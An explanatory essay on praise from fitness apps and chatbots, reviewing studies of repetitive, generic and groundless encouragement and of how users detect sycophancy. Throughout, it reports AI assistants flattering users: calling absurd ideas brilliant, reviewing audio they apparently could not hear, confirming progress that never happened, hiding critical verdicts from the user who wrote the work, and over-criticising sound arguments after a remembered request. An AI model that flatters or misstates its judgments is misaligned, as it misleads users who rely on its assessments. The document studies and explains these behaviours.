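Suppose a runner has read "Great job!" under every run for two months and no longer cares about it. On the first view, new wording won't help unless the app also stops praising her bad runs. On the second, the app could keep praising her as long as it took into account the days when she was ill or disappointed. A simpler possibility is that people may tire of any sentence they have read 25 times, even if it is deserved and well timed. In that case, the company only needs more sentences.

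Nobody seems to have designed a study to decide between these explanations. But several research groups have asked people what bothered them about a system's encouragement, and a few have deliberately varied the wording.

### What mental health professionals noticed in a chatbot's praise

Cognitive restructuring is a therapy technique in which a person identifies a distressing thought, looks for evidence for and against it, and replaces it with a more balanced one. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that guides users through these steps. It ran on GPT-4, with instructions and ten examples that the researchers wrote with five mental health professionals. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23, none with severe symptoms, used it on their own and produced 95 conversations. Four other professionals then each read 24 transcripts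 and said what they thought as they read.

They liked that the chatbot kept to the steps and that the conversation felt natural, and one professional said its questions resembled their own. All four thought it was good at acknowledging users' feelings. One was pleased that it varied its wording "instead of just affirming the same way every time".

The praise was less successful. The chatbot often fell back on "That's great" or "That's wonderful", and one professional objected that this didn't tell users what was great. When a user barely managed to give an example that might count against a distressing thought, the chatbot replied "That's a great example!" In another conversation, a professional found the relentless cheer "almost invalidating" because it did nothing to change the fact that other people had been mean to the user. The professionals worried about "toxic positivity", insistent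 optimism that dismisses real distress.

Wang and colleagues also had the impression that the chatbot used its upbeat phrases most when users engaged least. They give no count, but if they are right, the praise did vary with users' effort, but in the wrong direction. As a made-up example, suppose half of all answers are thoughtful, and the chatbot praises 40% of the thoughtful ones and 80% of the thin ones. Only one in three praised answers would then be thoughtful.

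The first view explains this as praise given without regard to quality, and the second as a failure to notice that the user was losing interest. One professional said that a series of short replies suggests a person doesn't want to engage, but the chatbot treated each message separately and carried on. It also took "maybe" for a yes, when people who say "maybe" in therapy often mean something closer to no. A therapist who noticed the reluctance would have asked about it instead of complimenting the user, so a chatbot that read the situation better might also have avoided the groundless praise.

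One of the professionals raised an objection that applies even to deserved praise. A client who hears "great" once may wonder "what if I don't get it the second time?" and work hard just to hear it again. Tying praise to results, as the first view suggests, could make this worse, because clients would sometimes go without it. Wang and colleagues propose replacing "That's great!" with "It sounds like you found something that works for you", which acknowledges what the user did without grading it. That would be an improvement, but it would become just as empty if the chatbot gave this response after every answer.

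These reactions came from four people whose profession teaches them to avoid grading clients, and who were reading other people's conversations. The 19 users themselves may not have minded the praise.

### Generic answers from a fitness coach

In *Give and Take* (2025), Loerakker, Stefanidi and colleagues gave 36 people from eight European countries a WHOOP fitness band for two weeks. The band's app includes WHOOP Coach, a chatbot based on GPT-4, which the researchers switched on for only one of the weeks, with the order randomized. They interviewed the participants after each week and read their diaries and their conversations with the coach.

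Praise was a minor theme, and the main complaint was that the coach gave generic answers. When a triathlete was told that a hard day was coming and that he should drink more, he reacted with "okay thanks, I know that already". Another participant thought Google or ChatGPT would have given better advice on sleep.

Some of the generic answers did contain praise. One participant, who had just received a list of sleep tips, asked "Am I sticking to consistency?" The coach replied "Great choice!" and offered tips on keeping to a routine, though the participant hadn't chosen anything. Another participant recalled the coach describing their recovery as "I don't know, 'brilliant' or something". They thought the overview was good on the whole, but the praise had evidently made little impression.

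Stock praise didn't put everyone off. One man asked why his recovery had been so low the day before. The coach answered that it had been "fantastic at 95%", added that he had spent 56% of his sleep in the most restorative stages, and finished with "Keep up the great work!" Strava's comment on Nash Consing's crash ended with the same phrase, but here it followed a good result and two figures. The man was among those who found the coach useful, and he had used it to plan a cycling session at the gym.

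Only one participant is quoted as objecting to flattery. He said AI always gives things "a more positive spin" because it doesn't want to demotivate people, so it never felt very reliable to him. This matches the first view's description of discounting, but he seems to have held this belief before using the coach, since he was talking about AI in general. He also complained that the coach didn't feel connected enough to his perspective.

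Complaints about negative wording were more prominent. One woman said it made her furious and sad to read in the morning that she had a large "sleep debt" and wouldn't be at top performance. The message didn't match how she felt or help her sleep more. Her reaction fits the second view if a gloomy message can be as badly matched as a cheerful one. Her case also suggests that designers may not fix empty praise by being frank about every poor number.

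First impressions often determined whether people used the coach at all. One participant opened it once, read something about her heart-rate variability and didn't continue the chat, though she would have liked it "if it was really very personalized somehow". The triathlete read the daily summaries but never asked a question, because the summaries seemed so basic. Repetition can't explain why someone stops after one message. These users seem to have felt that the messages could have been sent to anyone, which is a different problem from getting the same message every day.

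Loerakker and colleagues attributed this partly to what users supplied. The coach gave more specific answers to people who had recorded plenty of data and asked precise questions. That may be true, but beginners have little data and often don't know what to ask, so they would get the vaguest answers.

The study is good evidence of what people mention unprompted after a short time with such a coach, but weaker evidence about praise. The interviews covered the whole product, and each participant had the coach for only a week, so a habit that takes a month to become irritating wouldn't have shown up.

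### Hearing the same thing for weeks

*Send Me a Different Message* (Kocielnik and Hsieh, 2017) tested repetition directly, using motivational messages rather than praise. In an online experiment, 122 people read four web pages about health, each with a pop-up message about exercise. Some saw the same basic claim every time, while others saw a different benefit of exercise on each page. On five-point scales, the people who saw varied messages reported less annoyance (3.07 against 3.85) and less boredom (3.17 against 3.79), and rated the messages more helpful (3.57 against 2.44).

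The researchers then ran a two-week test in daily life, sending 27 people four prompts a day to do a short exercise, such as a dozen lunges. For one group, every prompt began with "Exercising is good for your health." The other group got sentences that online workers had written, chosen to suit each participant's values. This second group did an average of 2.90 exercises a day, against 2.45 in the first, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. The researchers hadn't collected enough sentences for 56 prompts, so the average participant saw each sentence about three times. Each further repetition of a sentence roughly halved the odds that the person would do the exercise, even after allowing for how long the study had been running.

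So far this supports the idea that people simply tire of phrases. But the group with varied messages also rated them much less helpful, 2.69 against 3.93, the opposite of the online result. The interviews suggest why. People who always got the same sentence soon stopped reading it. One said "my brain just looped past entirely" and went straight to the exercise, so the message worked well as a plain reminder. People with varied messages kept reading, so they noticed when a sentence made no sense or didn't suit the exercise, the time of day or where they were. One was baffled by a message that seemed to equate exercise with nature.

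Variety seems to hold people's attention but also lead them to expect messages that fit. A language model can easily rephrase "great job" endlessly. But if Kocielnik and Hsieh's result carries over to praise, a company that adds variety without better information about the user may find that more people read the messages and more complain about them. The field study was small, however, and its messages were sent before the exercise, so they couldn't be wrong about how it had gone.

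The clearest test of repeated praise involved Karen, an animated exercise counsellor on a computer screen. Twenty-four people aged 55 to 75 began months of daily conversations with her. In one script, Karen greeted every completed goal with "Congratulations. Looks like mission accomplished on the exercise." In the other, the wording of the congratulations varied, as did the order of topics and the background picture. Six people dropped out, and the rest switched scripts partway through. They talked to Karen on more days when the script varied, and were more likely to say they very much wanted to continue.

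Karen's praise depended on results in both scripts, so unconditional praise can't explain why people came back less often for the fixed one. Repetition evidently puts people off by itself, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the praise and how much from the topics and pictures. Unexpectedly, people walked less with the varied script, even though they used the program more. Perhaps a fixed phrase is better for building a habit, or perhaps the livelier Karen seemed less serious.

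Sillice, Morokoff and colleagues (2018), in *Using Relational Agents to Promote Exercise and Sun Protection*, found similar results when they interviewed 34 people who had used another animated counsellor in a year-long programme. The counsellor complimented users who reached their weekly goals ("You did an excellent job! You should be proud of yourself") and gave the others encouragement and practical suggestions. Twelve of the 34 said the interaction was sometimes repetitive or overly general, and 15 found the counsellor less judgmental or less overbearing than a person would be. Everyone rated their satisfaction at seven out of ten or higher.

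That approval comes from a favourable sample. The programme assigned 490 people to the counsellor, but the researchers invited only the 216 who completed it and the follow-up surveys. Anyone who quit out of boredom was unlikely to be among the 34. People in the counsellor's group also averaged only about one session every seven weeks, so users may tire of a script even without daily contact. The results treat "repetitive or overly general" as a single category, so they don't show how many of the 12 would have been satisfied with new phrases.

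Kumar, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Agents for Improving Engagement with Behavior Change Interventions*, tested two mindfulness chatbots on 502 people, and participants complained of repetitive replies within a single session. For a three-week study with 54 people, the researchers replaced GPT-3 with GPT-4, partly to reduce repetition, and gave one of the chatbots a friendlier personality. People with access to the friendlier chatbot started and completed more exercises than those without it. Because the personality and the model changed together, this result doesn't show how much the less repetitive wording contributed.

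The systematic review *Promoting Physical Activity Through Conversational Agents* reports that participants in many exercise programmes felt the novelty wear off and used them less. It recommends more varied content, as well as messages that respond to the weather, the time of day and how long the user has been sitting. Such messages improve both variety and fit, which is sensible for a designer, but if they worked, a researcher couldn't tell which of the two had helped.

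Repeated encouragement doesn't always lose its effect. In *The impact of encouraging utterances* (Xiang and Kikuchi, 2026), 18 older adults in Japan talked about everyday worries once a week for six weeks, either with a person or with a small robot. From the third week, each conversation ended with encouragement, in the form of an offer of help or a light distraction such as a warm bath. Participants rated how encouraging it was out of 100. In the two robot groups, the average rose from 70 in the third week to 89 and 87 in the sixth. With four or five people in each group, the exact figures mean little, but they show no sign that participants got bored. It may have helped that the conversations were a week apart and that the robot responded to a new worry each time.

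Two comments from that study are more useful than the averages. One participant marked a suggestion down because it felt like the previous week's, although the two were different. Some of Kocielnik and Hsieh's participants also noticed that their messages differed in wording but had much the same tone. So people can recognise a repeated type of remark as well as a repeated sentence, and swapping "Great job!" for "Fantastic effort!" may not make praise feel less repetitive. For another of Xiang and Kikuchi's participants, the problem was poor fit. This person gave 30 points to the suggestion of watching a film and said that music would have earned 100.

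### Four faults that often occur together

The complaints in these studies fall into four groups, each with a different remedy.

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stock wording | The therapy chatbot's frequent "That's great" and "That's wonderful" | More varied phrases |
| Lack of specifics | WHOOP Coach's summaries, which users found superficial | Saying what was good, and why |
| Praise without grounds | "That's a great example!" when the user had barely given one | Praising only what meets a standard |
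| Wrong mood | Cheerful replies to a user whom other people had treated badly | Responding to the user's situation |

A single comment can have all four problems, as the end of Strava's comment on Consing's crash did. Any of the four remedies would have improved it, so striking anecdotes like this one don't help much in choosing among them.

The evidence for the four is uneven. Repetition has the best experimental support, because researchers have varied the wording and observed how people behaved. Lack of specifics is the most common complaint from people using a real product. The car-voice experiment and the professionals' remarks about toxic positivity support wrong mood.

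Users mention groundless praise, the main fault in the first view, least often. That doesn't make it harmless, because it is harder to detect than stale or vague wording. Users can spot stale or vague wording just by reading it, but to tell that praise is groundless, they have to know how good their work was or what the system would have written about something worse. The professionals could tell because they saw the users' thin answers and knew what a good answer looked like.

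Specific praise is also easy to confuse with well-grounded praise. "Great job holding 5:40 per kilometre for eight kilometres" is specific, and a runner may find it more convincing than "Great job". But if the app would have written "Great job holding 6:30" after a slower run, the pace is the only information in the message, and she could have read that off her watch. Adding details to unconditional praise could therefore resolve users' most common complaint while leaving the praise as uninformative as before, although the details do give users something to check.

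### An experiment that would separate them

A fitness app could test the competing explanations by randomly assigning each new user one of eight versions of its comments. The versions would combine two kinds of wording (a fixed set of sentences or a large stock), two rules for praise (after every run, or only after runs that meet the user's own target) and two kinds of tone (always upbeat, or adjusted to how the user says she feels). All the comments would include the same figures about the run, so that no version was more specific than another.

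The rule for praise and the tone are hard to pull apart, because a writer who adopts a gentler tone after a bad run usually drops the compliment too. The designers would have to write comments that are cheerful without praising and comments that praise without being cheerful. For a runner who slept badly and missed her target, they might look like this:

| | Always upbeat | Adjusted to the runner |
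|---|---|---|
| Praise after every run | "Great run! Bring on Thursday!" | "Great run. That was a short night, so take it easy today." |
| Praise only when she meets her target | "Run saved! Bring on Thursday!" | "Run saved. That was a short night, so take it easy today." |

After a good run on a good day, all four versions would read "Great run! Bring on Thursday!" Those days would give the cleanest comparison, because runners would read the same words after different histories of feedback. If the first view is right, the words should be worth more to runners whose app has sometimes withheld them. The researchers could check this by asking runners to rate the run before and after reading the comment. If the second view is right, the rule for praise should make little difference on those days, and the versions' effects should differ mainly when a runner is ill, tired or disappointed. If people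 just tire of phrases, fixed wording should do worse over the weeks, even when the praise is deserved and the tone is right.

Kocielnik and Hsieh's results also suggest that varied wording might get more people to read the comments but lower their opinion of the badly matched ones. A trial that measured only how often people opened the comments would then favour variety, while one that measured only satisfaction might favour the fixed sentence.

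Runners praised only for meeting a target would also be praised less often, and they might value the praise simply because it is rare. A ninth group, praised just as often but on randomly chosen runs, could control for this. Asaba and colleagues' third experiment dealt with the same problem.

The trial would have to last for months to include enough bad runs. Three runs a week for 12 weeks produce 36 comments, and if one run in six goes badly, only six of those comments will follow a bad run. The trial would also need far more people than any of the studies above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect of 0.3 standard deviations from any one of the three changes, it would need about 350 runners in total across the eight versions. Detecting an interaction of the same size, such as variety making a poor fit more annoying, would take about 1,400. The researchers should keep following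 runners who stop opening the comments, since they are the most likely to have found them repetitive, generic or false.

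## How users find out that the praise is unconditional

If a runner sees "Great run!" under nearly every workout, she may usually run well, or the app may praise nearly everything. She can find out which is true by tracking what gets praised, and the two coaches from the first view show how long that takes. The selective coach praises 90% of good sessions and 20% of bad ones. The lavish coach, whose praise is close to unconditional, praises 98% of good sessions and 95% of bad ones.

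Suppose she starts out thinking she is equally likely to have either coach. Each compliment then multiplies the odds that she has the lavish coach by the share of such sessions that the lavish coach praises, divided by the share the selective coach praises.

The lavish coach praises 98% of good sessions and the selective coach 90%, a ratio of about 1.09. Ten praised good sessions therefore multiply the odds that she has the lavish coach by about 2.3, which raises the chance from 50% to only 70%. For bad sessions the rates are 95% and 20%, a ratio of 4.75, so two praised bad sessions raise the chance from 50% to 96%. One compliment on a bad session is as strong evidence as about 18 on good ones. A bad session without praise is even stronger evidence, because the selective coach withholds praise 80% of the time and the lavish coach only 5%. One such session would lower the chance from 50% to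 about 6%.

A poor result shows a user that the praise is unconditional only if she knows the result was poor. If she mistakes a bad run for a good one, she will count the compliment as just another routine compliment. Praise can encourage that mistake, as it did in Fogg and Nass's experiment.

A runner who can't tell which of her runs were bad can still learn something about her coach if she knows roughly how many were. If half were bad, the selective coach would praise about 55% of her runs and the lavish coach 96.5%, so ten compliments in a row would make her more than 99% sure that she has the lavish coach. If she believes that nine in ten of her runs are good, the same ten compliments would make her only 84% sure. People who think highly of their own work therefore take longer to recognize a flatterer.

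### How ChatGPT users noticed

Some real users look for the same kinds of evidence, though they don't do this arithmetic. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people describe sycophantic behavior on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit community with 11.2 million members. Using 73 keywords, they collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from July to December 2025, written by 54,014 people. They sorted these descriptions into themes, then estimated how common some themes were by counting words. They paraphrased every quotation to protect the posters.

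Many users noticed that replies began with "Beautiful", "Perfect" or "Absolutely phenomenal question" and ended with an offer to do more. One user complained that ChatGPT complimented even purely technical questions before answering them.

Other users relied on something they already knew, such as how good their own writing was. One user planning a startup with ChatGPT deliberately suggested weak business logic and bad ideas, and found that it supported them all.

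Some users compared ChatGPT with other sources, including search engines, books, other chatbots and earlier versions of ChatGPT. A few reported that Claude or Gemini criticised what ChatGPT had praised. One advised checking at least three independent sources.

Finally, users noticed that answers changed depending on how they asked. One said that ChatGPT would give one answer and then reverse it the next time, on subjects from dental care to cars.

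Submitting work of known quality, comparing sources and looking for inconsistency correspond closely to the three kinds of information in Harold Kelley's theory. McArthur's experiment did not establish whether people look for this information unprompted, but some of these users evidently did.

Only the startup founder, who knew the ideas were bad, had evidence comparable in strength to seeing a bad session praised. A rival chatbot's criticism is harder to interpret because the rival may just be harsher. Agreement between two chatbots may only mean that their developers trained them in similar ways.

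### Stock phrases as a warning sign

Repeated wording is the easiest sign to notice. A programmer started the thread *You're absolutely right!* on the forum for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, because the assistant always opened its replies with those words. The programmer found this alarming. Someone suggested writing a rule against the phrase, but added that "in that case, it will not be clear who is right". Programmers now use the phrase to joke about assistants that agree with everything.

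One of the Reddit users complained that ChatGPT declared them correct after every objection, including some they knew were wrong. "You're absolutely right!" is strong evidence of flattery after an invalid correction, but not after a valid one, because an honest assistant would concede a valid point too. Anyone can test for this by disputing an answer they know to be correct, for example by insisting that 17 × 6 is 104.

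A stock phrase by itself is a less reliable sign, because useful comments can follow it, as they did in the exam feedback that opened with "Good work". The absence of such phrases doesn't prove much either, because a developer can stop an assistant from saying "You're absolutely right!" without making its judgments any more critical. Users who rely on the phrase as a warning would then lose it.

### Submitting work that is bad on purpose

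Users can test the praise by submitting something they know is bad, rather than waiting for a bad result. During the faulty GPT-4o update, a user pitched ChatGPT a deliberately absurd business selling excrement as a gag gift. According to the reply, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on a blog, the idea was "absolutely brilliant" and the user had an "incredible instinct" for balancing absurdity.

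In April 2026, the YouTuber Jonas Čeika sent ChatGPT a recording of fart sound effects and asked what it thought of "my music". ChatGPT praised its "late-night, slightly eerie vibe". Futurism reported that the hosts of the podcast *Pod Save America* joked about the exchange.

A journalist repeated the test for Gizmodo's *If You Make Fart Music, ChatGPT Will Be the Most Supportive Girlfriend*, using an eight-second fart sound in a file renamed "My Song" to hide what it was. ChatGPT replied that the foundation was solid, "which is the hardest part". The journalist then submitted a different fart sound as a new recording of the song, and ChatGPT called it "a clear step up". The second submission tests whether the assistant will confirm progress that never happened. Anyone can do the same by resubmitting an unchanged essay and describing it as revised.

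But flattery may not be the main fault here. ChatGPT also commented on the delivery of vocals that didn't exist. In PC Gamer's *ChatGPT will praise the mood and 'bedroom/DIY texture' of fart sounds* (2026), a writer submitted a link to Čeika's 37-second clip and received a breakdown that included 43 seconds of music past the end of the clip. A model that couldn't process the audio and guessed what an amateur recording usually sounds like might write much the same review. ChatGPT also offered criticism, giving the writer's clip 5.5 to 6 out of 10 for execution and telling Gizmodo's journalist that the bass was slightly buried.

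These tests show that the comments had little to do with the recordings, which is enough to make the praise worthless, but they don't show why this happened. Claude told Gizmodo's journalist that it couldn't listen to audio, which was more useful than any of the reviews.

A better test compares two versions of real work. Suppose a student has a history essay that her tutor marked highly. She makes a copy, changes its conclusion to contradict the evidence, and deletes its only counterargument. She gives each version to a separate new chat and asks, "What mark out of ten would you give this essay, and what is its main weakness?" If the original gets 9 and the spoiled copy gets 8 with no mention of the contradiction, she has reason to doubt the praise.

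The model may have missed the contradiction, though. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found only seven of the errors. Those were early models, but any model can overlook something. The student can check by asking in another chat whether the spoiled essay's conclusion follows from its evidence, and then asking the same about the good version. If the model answers no for the spoiled essay and yes for the good one, it can detect the contradiction but left it out of its general feedback.

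The damage should also be realistic in size, because a model that rejects gibberish may still praise every competent draft equally. The student wants to know how it treats drafts like hers.

Few runners will want to spoil a workout for a test, but they can use past workouts. A runner could choose ten old comments, five from runs that met her target and five from runs that clearly didn't. A friend would hide the dates and figures and shuffle the comments, and the runner would try to identify the five from good runs. If she guessed, she would get all five right only once in 252 attempts, but at least four right about one time in ten. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the wording distinguishes good runs from bad ones, while four out of five could easily be luck.

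### Presenting the same text as a stranger's

Another test is to present the same work as someone else's and as the user's own. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, using 200 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They first asked seven models to comment on the actions of "the narrator", then sent them the same posts as if a user were describing their own behaviour.

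In one post, a juror described recognising the defendant as a bully from college, keeping quiet about it and pushing for a conviction. When asked about the narrator, a model called this highly unethical and potentially illegal. When replying to the juror directly, the same model wrote that the experience must have been surprising, that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial, and that jurors are expected to be impartial.

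When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it often withheld that judgment from the user, at rates from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. The opposite change was rare, at 4.0% for Llama and zero for Claude. The pattern held for all seven models, though they are no longer the newest. Li and colleagues compared verdicts rather than tone, so politeness doesn't explain the results.

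Their two conditions differed in the question asked as well as in ownership. They asked for an evaluation of the narrator in one, but sent the user's version with no question attached. Somebody who tells a story without asking for a verdict may get sympathy for that reason alone. Users who try the comparison themselves can avoid this problem by asking the same question both times.

A student who disowns the text should avoid criticizing it as well. In the test by Naveed and Fain, "I did not write" had little effect on the default model's feedback, while "I really dislike" nearly always made it more negative. "Someone else wrote this essay" is therefore a better prompt than "I found this essay online and it seems weak".

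When testers change the stated owner of the work, they may also change other details. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes 21 ways of presenting an opinion, which vary in the speaker's confidence and the stakes, among other things. In Li's experiment, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash about the user's emotional state raised its sycophancy by 17 to 25 percentage points, so mentioning a bad week could distort the test.

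The student can combine both tests by submitting each essay, good and spoiled, once as her own and once as a stranger's. The table shows invented marks and how she might interpret them.

| Own, good | Own, spoiled | Stranger's, good | Stranger's, spoiled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 4 | The model detects the damage but mostly hides it from the writer |
| 9 | 5 | 8 | 4 | Writers get an extra point, but the marks still reflect quality |
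| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | The model praises everything or can't detect the damage |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | The model criticises everything or can't detect the damage |

Marks vary between chats, so a one-point difference in a single trial means little. Testing several essays is better than repeating the test with one, because a model may miss a particular fault every time.

The mark an AI gives to work presented as a stranger's may also be wrong. Given the same 200 posts, all presented as a stranger's, Qwen 2.5 found the narrator in the wrong in 58% of cases and Claude in 94%. A user who gets different marks for the same work when presenting it as their own and as a stranger's can tell that ownership affects the verdict, but not which verdict is right.

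Users can make a similar comparison after a dispute. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models accept an argument more often when a user raises it as an objection than when they see it side by side with the original answer. A user who has just persuaded an assistant to accept their answer can paste both answers into a new chat, without saying who wrote which, and ask which is better. If the assistant in the new chat picks the original answer, the first one probably changed its position because the user objected rather than because the objection was good.

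Earlier conversations can distort all these tests. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gives a reason in its title to turn off memory and start a new chat for each test. This lets the student test the model itself, but the assistant she uses every day has her history, so she would have to repeat the tests with memory on to learn about the feedback she normally gets.

A user who tests an assistant's praise on essays may learn little about how it will respond to an account of a quarrel, because sycophancy can vary by subject. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. One criterion was whether praise was proportional to the merit of the user's ideas. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality,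 according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

### What users did next

About 8% of the discussion that Noshin and colleagues collected concerned instructions meant to reduce sycophancy. Some users told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning or asked it what they were overlooking. One had learned to hide the preferred answer by asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of whether bananas might be making them ill. Another found that telling ChatGPT how to begin its replies worked better than telling it how not to. A third replaced "You are" with "Be" in the instructions and got a tone like that of Amazon's Alexa. Nobody tested these tips systematically, so they may not work for other people.

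Other users skipped the compliments. One described their eyes jumping automatically to where the content starts. This is easy and may be enough if only the opening is inflated, but it doesn't help when the flattery has affected the advice itself. Some switched to another chatbot, such as Grok, and some stopped having personal conversations with AI. One person abandoned a project after realising their confidence in it had come from ChatGPT's flattery.

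The researchers found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in 9.96% of the discussion, negative feelings in 9.46%, and mentions of a problem with trust in only 1.29%. Some people who welcomed validation were dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and several said it had helped them through a crisis. One defended it by citing Carl Rogers's unconditional positive regard, although Rogers distinguished such regard from favourable judgments.

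These percentages are rough. The researchers measured feelings with a standard list of emotional words, which would probably count sarcasm such as "I love how every question I ask is brilliant" as positive. The 73 search terms also included general words such as "letter", "press" and "conversation". Noshin and colleagues removed irrelevant posts by hand for their close reading, but they describe the counts as covering the whole dataset. The gap of half a percentage point between positive and negative feelings is therefore too small to interpret.

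The posters also chose to post, so the sample leaves out people who never noticed the flattery and probably most of those who noticed but didn't care. The study is good evidence of how people detect unconditional praise, but it can't be used to estimate how many people detect it.

### Criticism can be unconditional too

Telling an assistant to be critical can replace indiscriminate praise with indiscriminate criticism. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model stores such a request in memory. In the experiment, a user described a setback caused by lenient feedback, such as a report that someone had approved without checking, and complained of getting reassurance instead of corrections. The model could save a note about this for later sessions. In a new session, it evaluated 40 sound arguments.

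Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 1% of the sound arguments without a note and about 60% with one. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 64.5% with a note. Requests for kindness had the opposite effect. When a user had shared a painful event and asked for gentleness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, compared with 21% without the note.

At a false-alarm rate of 60%, criticism is nearly as uninformative as the lavish coach's praise. If half of a user's arguments are unsound and the model catches all of them, a complaint would still raise the chance that an argument is unsound from 50% to only about 62%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a complaint would raise that chance to 99%.

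Liang and colleagues tested remembered complaints, not a direct request to be harsh. But the custom instructions that Reddit users recommend are much like the notes in this experiment, because the model reads both as standing rules before each task. A user who has written "challenge everything I say" can't assume that the weaknesses the model then lists are real.

The guidelines for *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on grammar and translation, suggest a check for contributors who suspect that a model has flagged a sentence for the wrong reason. The contributor corrects the real error and submits the sentence again. If the model still reports an error, that report is a false alarm. The check is less conclusive for essays, because a good editor can always find something else to improve. A student can instead look at whether the complaints become less serious as she fixes the faults.

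### People who don't notice

Reddit threads and deliberate tests come from people who already suspect a problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied people who had no such warning. They asked 24 undergraduates, all new to machine learning, to repair two faulty programs that trained prediction models. Each student spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, working on one with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that usually corrected them.

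The students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, the latter statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the students had noticed any difference between the chatbots. Seven described a difference related to sycophancy, for example that one chatbot just confirmed their thoughts. Five noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. The other 12 noticed no difference.

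The students sensed that they had improved the program less with the agreeable chatbot, but some blamed themselves. One thought the poor result came from asking uninformed questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked it for any. The calculation with the two coaches assumes that the runner already considers both possibilities, but a student who never considers that the chatbot might endorse anything can see a bad result and learn nothing about the chatbot.

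Knowing about sycophancy in general didn't help students much in recognising it. Twelve students described everyday chatbots that gave inconsistent answers in order to agree with them, but eight of these students had not identified the same behaviour in the chatbot they had just used. Frequent chatbot use didn't predict who would notice it either.

Three students said they treat an upbeat, agreeable tone as a sign that the answer may be wrong. That rule wouldn't have helped them here, because the researchers designed the two chatbots to sound similar. The corrective chatbot might also begin with "Great idea" before explaining the mistake.

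The experiment tested agreement with mistaken ideas. Praise may be easier to spot because it comes in recognisable phrases. The researchers also think 15 minutes may have been too short, since some students recalled differences only after further questions. But these students could compare two chatbots, and an interviewer asked them about differences. Cheng's participants, who talked to only one chatbot, also had trouble noticing its bias. Most people at home also have no second chatbot for comparison, and they may never find out unless they get a bad result and suspect the assistant.

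## Does unconditional praise cost an assistant its users' trust?

In the Reddit posts that Noshin and colleagues studied, some users who had noticed ChatGPT's flattery said they could no longer trust its evaluation. But Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot more when it approved of whatever they had done.

Part of the conflict comes from the different meanings of "trust". A runner who trusts an app may think it is honest, believe a particular compliment, follow its advice, or want to keep using it. These don't always go together, so she may enjoy using the app every day without believing its praise.

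### Compliments with and without agreement

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) tested compliments and agreement separately. Each of 224 American adults spent about six minutes discussing self-driving cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. All four began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two then took the participant's side, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot was warm and gave compliments such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other was neutral and professional.

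Participants then rated perceived authenticity, meaning how far they believed the responses were honest rather than put on to please them. The table shows the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Took the participant's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral manner | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot that both complimented and agreed, the closest to unconditional praise, scored lowest on authenticity. Agreement lowered authenticity by about half a point when it came with compliments and raised it by about 0.4 of a point when it didn't. This interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.033) but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation not explained by other factors (partial eta squared = 0.02). Judging by the standard errors, neither difference is clear on its own, and the firmer result is that they go in opposite directions.

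A further analysis suggested that trust followed the same pattern. People who found a chatbot authentic also considered it more reliable, felt closer to it and were keener to use it again. However, all these answers came from one questionnaire, so some people may have rated everything higher because they liked the chatbot.

Compliments also raised trust by giving people a stronger sense of human contact, which researchers call social presence. The complimentary chatbots averaged 4.10 on this measure and the neutral ones 3.56 (partial eta squared 0.03). People felt less irritated and resistant when the chatbot agreed with them (2.09 against 2.75, partial eta squared 0.04).

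Of the people who received both compliments and agreement, 26 expressed scepticism in their written comments. One compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. But a participant whose chatbot had agreed neutrally attributed this to the quality of their argument, writing "I think I was making good points". In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that subtle agreement is much harder to detect. If a company toned down the praise from an assistant that approves of everything, users might therefore trust it more, even though it would be no more reliable.

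The researchers also told one chatbot to praise people throughout, whatever their opinion, while presenting both sides. Its authenticity score was still among the highest, and several participants liked being acknowledged and challenged at the same time. Automatic compliments may reduce trust in an assistant only slightly if the rest of the reply shows independent judgment.

The experiment may understate the effect of strong flattery. Participants gave the complimentary chatbots an average rating of 4.97 for being warm and complimentary, and the neutral ones 4.81, so the two didn't seem very different. The chatbots also complimented people's opinions, not their work.

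### An accurate assistant that people liked less

Naveed and Fain also tested the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini from their feedback benchmark with people: the default and versions told to be accurate, to be gentle, or to affirm the user. In the first of two studies, 200 people each discussed three proposals, such as making a four-day working week standard, with one version and rated the conversations on five-point scales.

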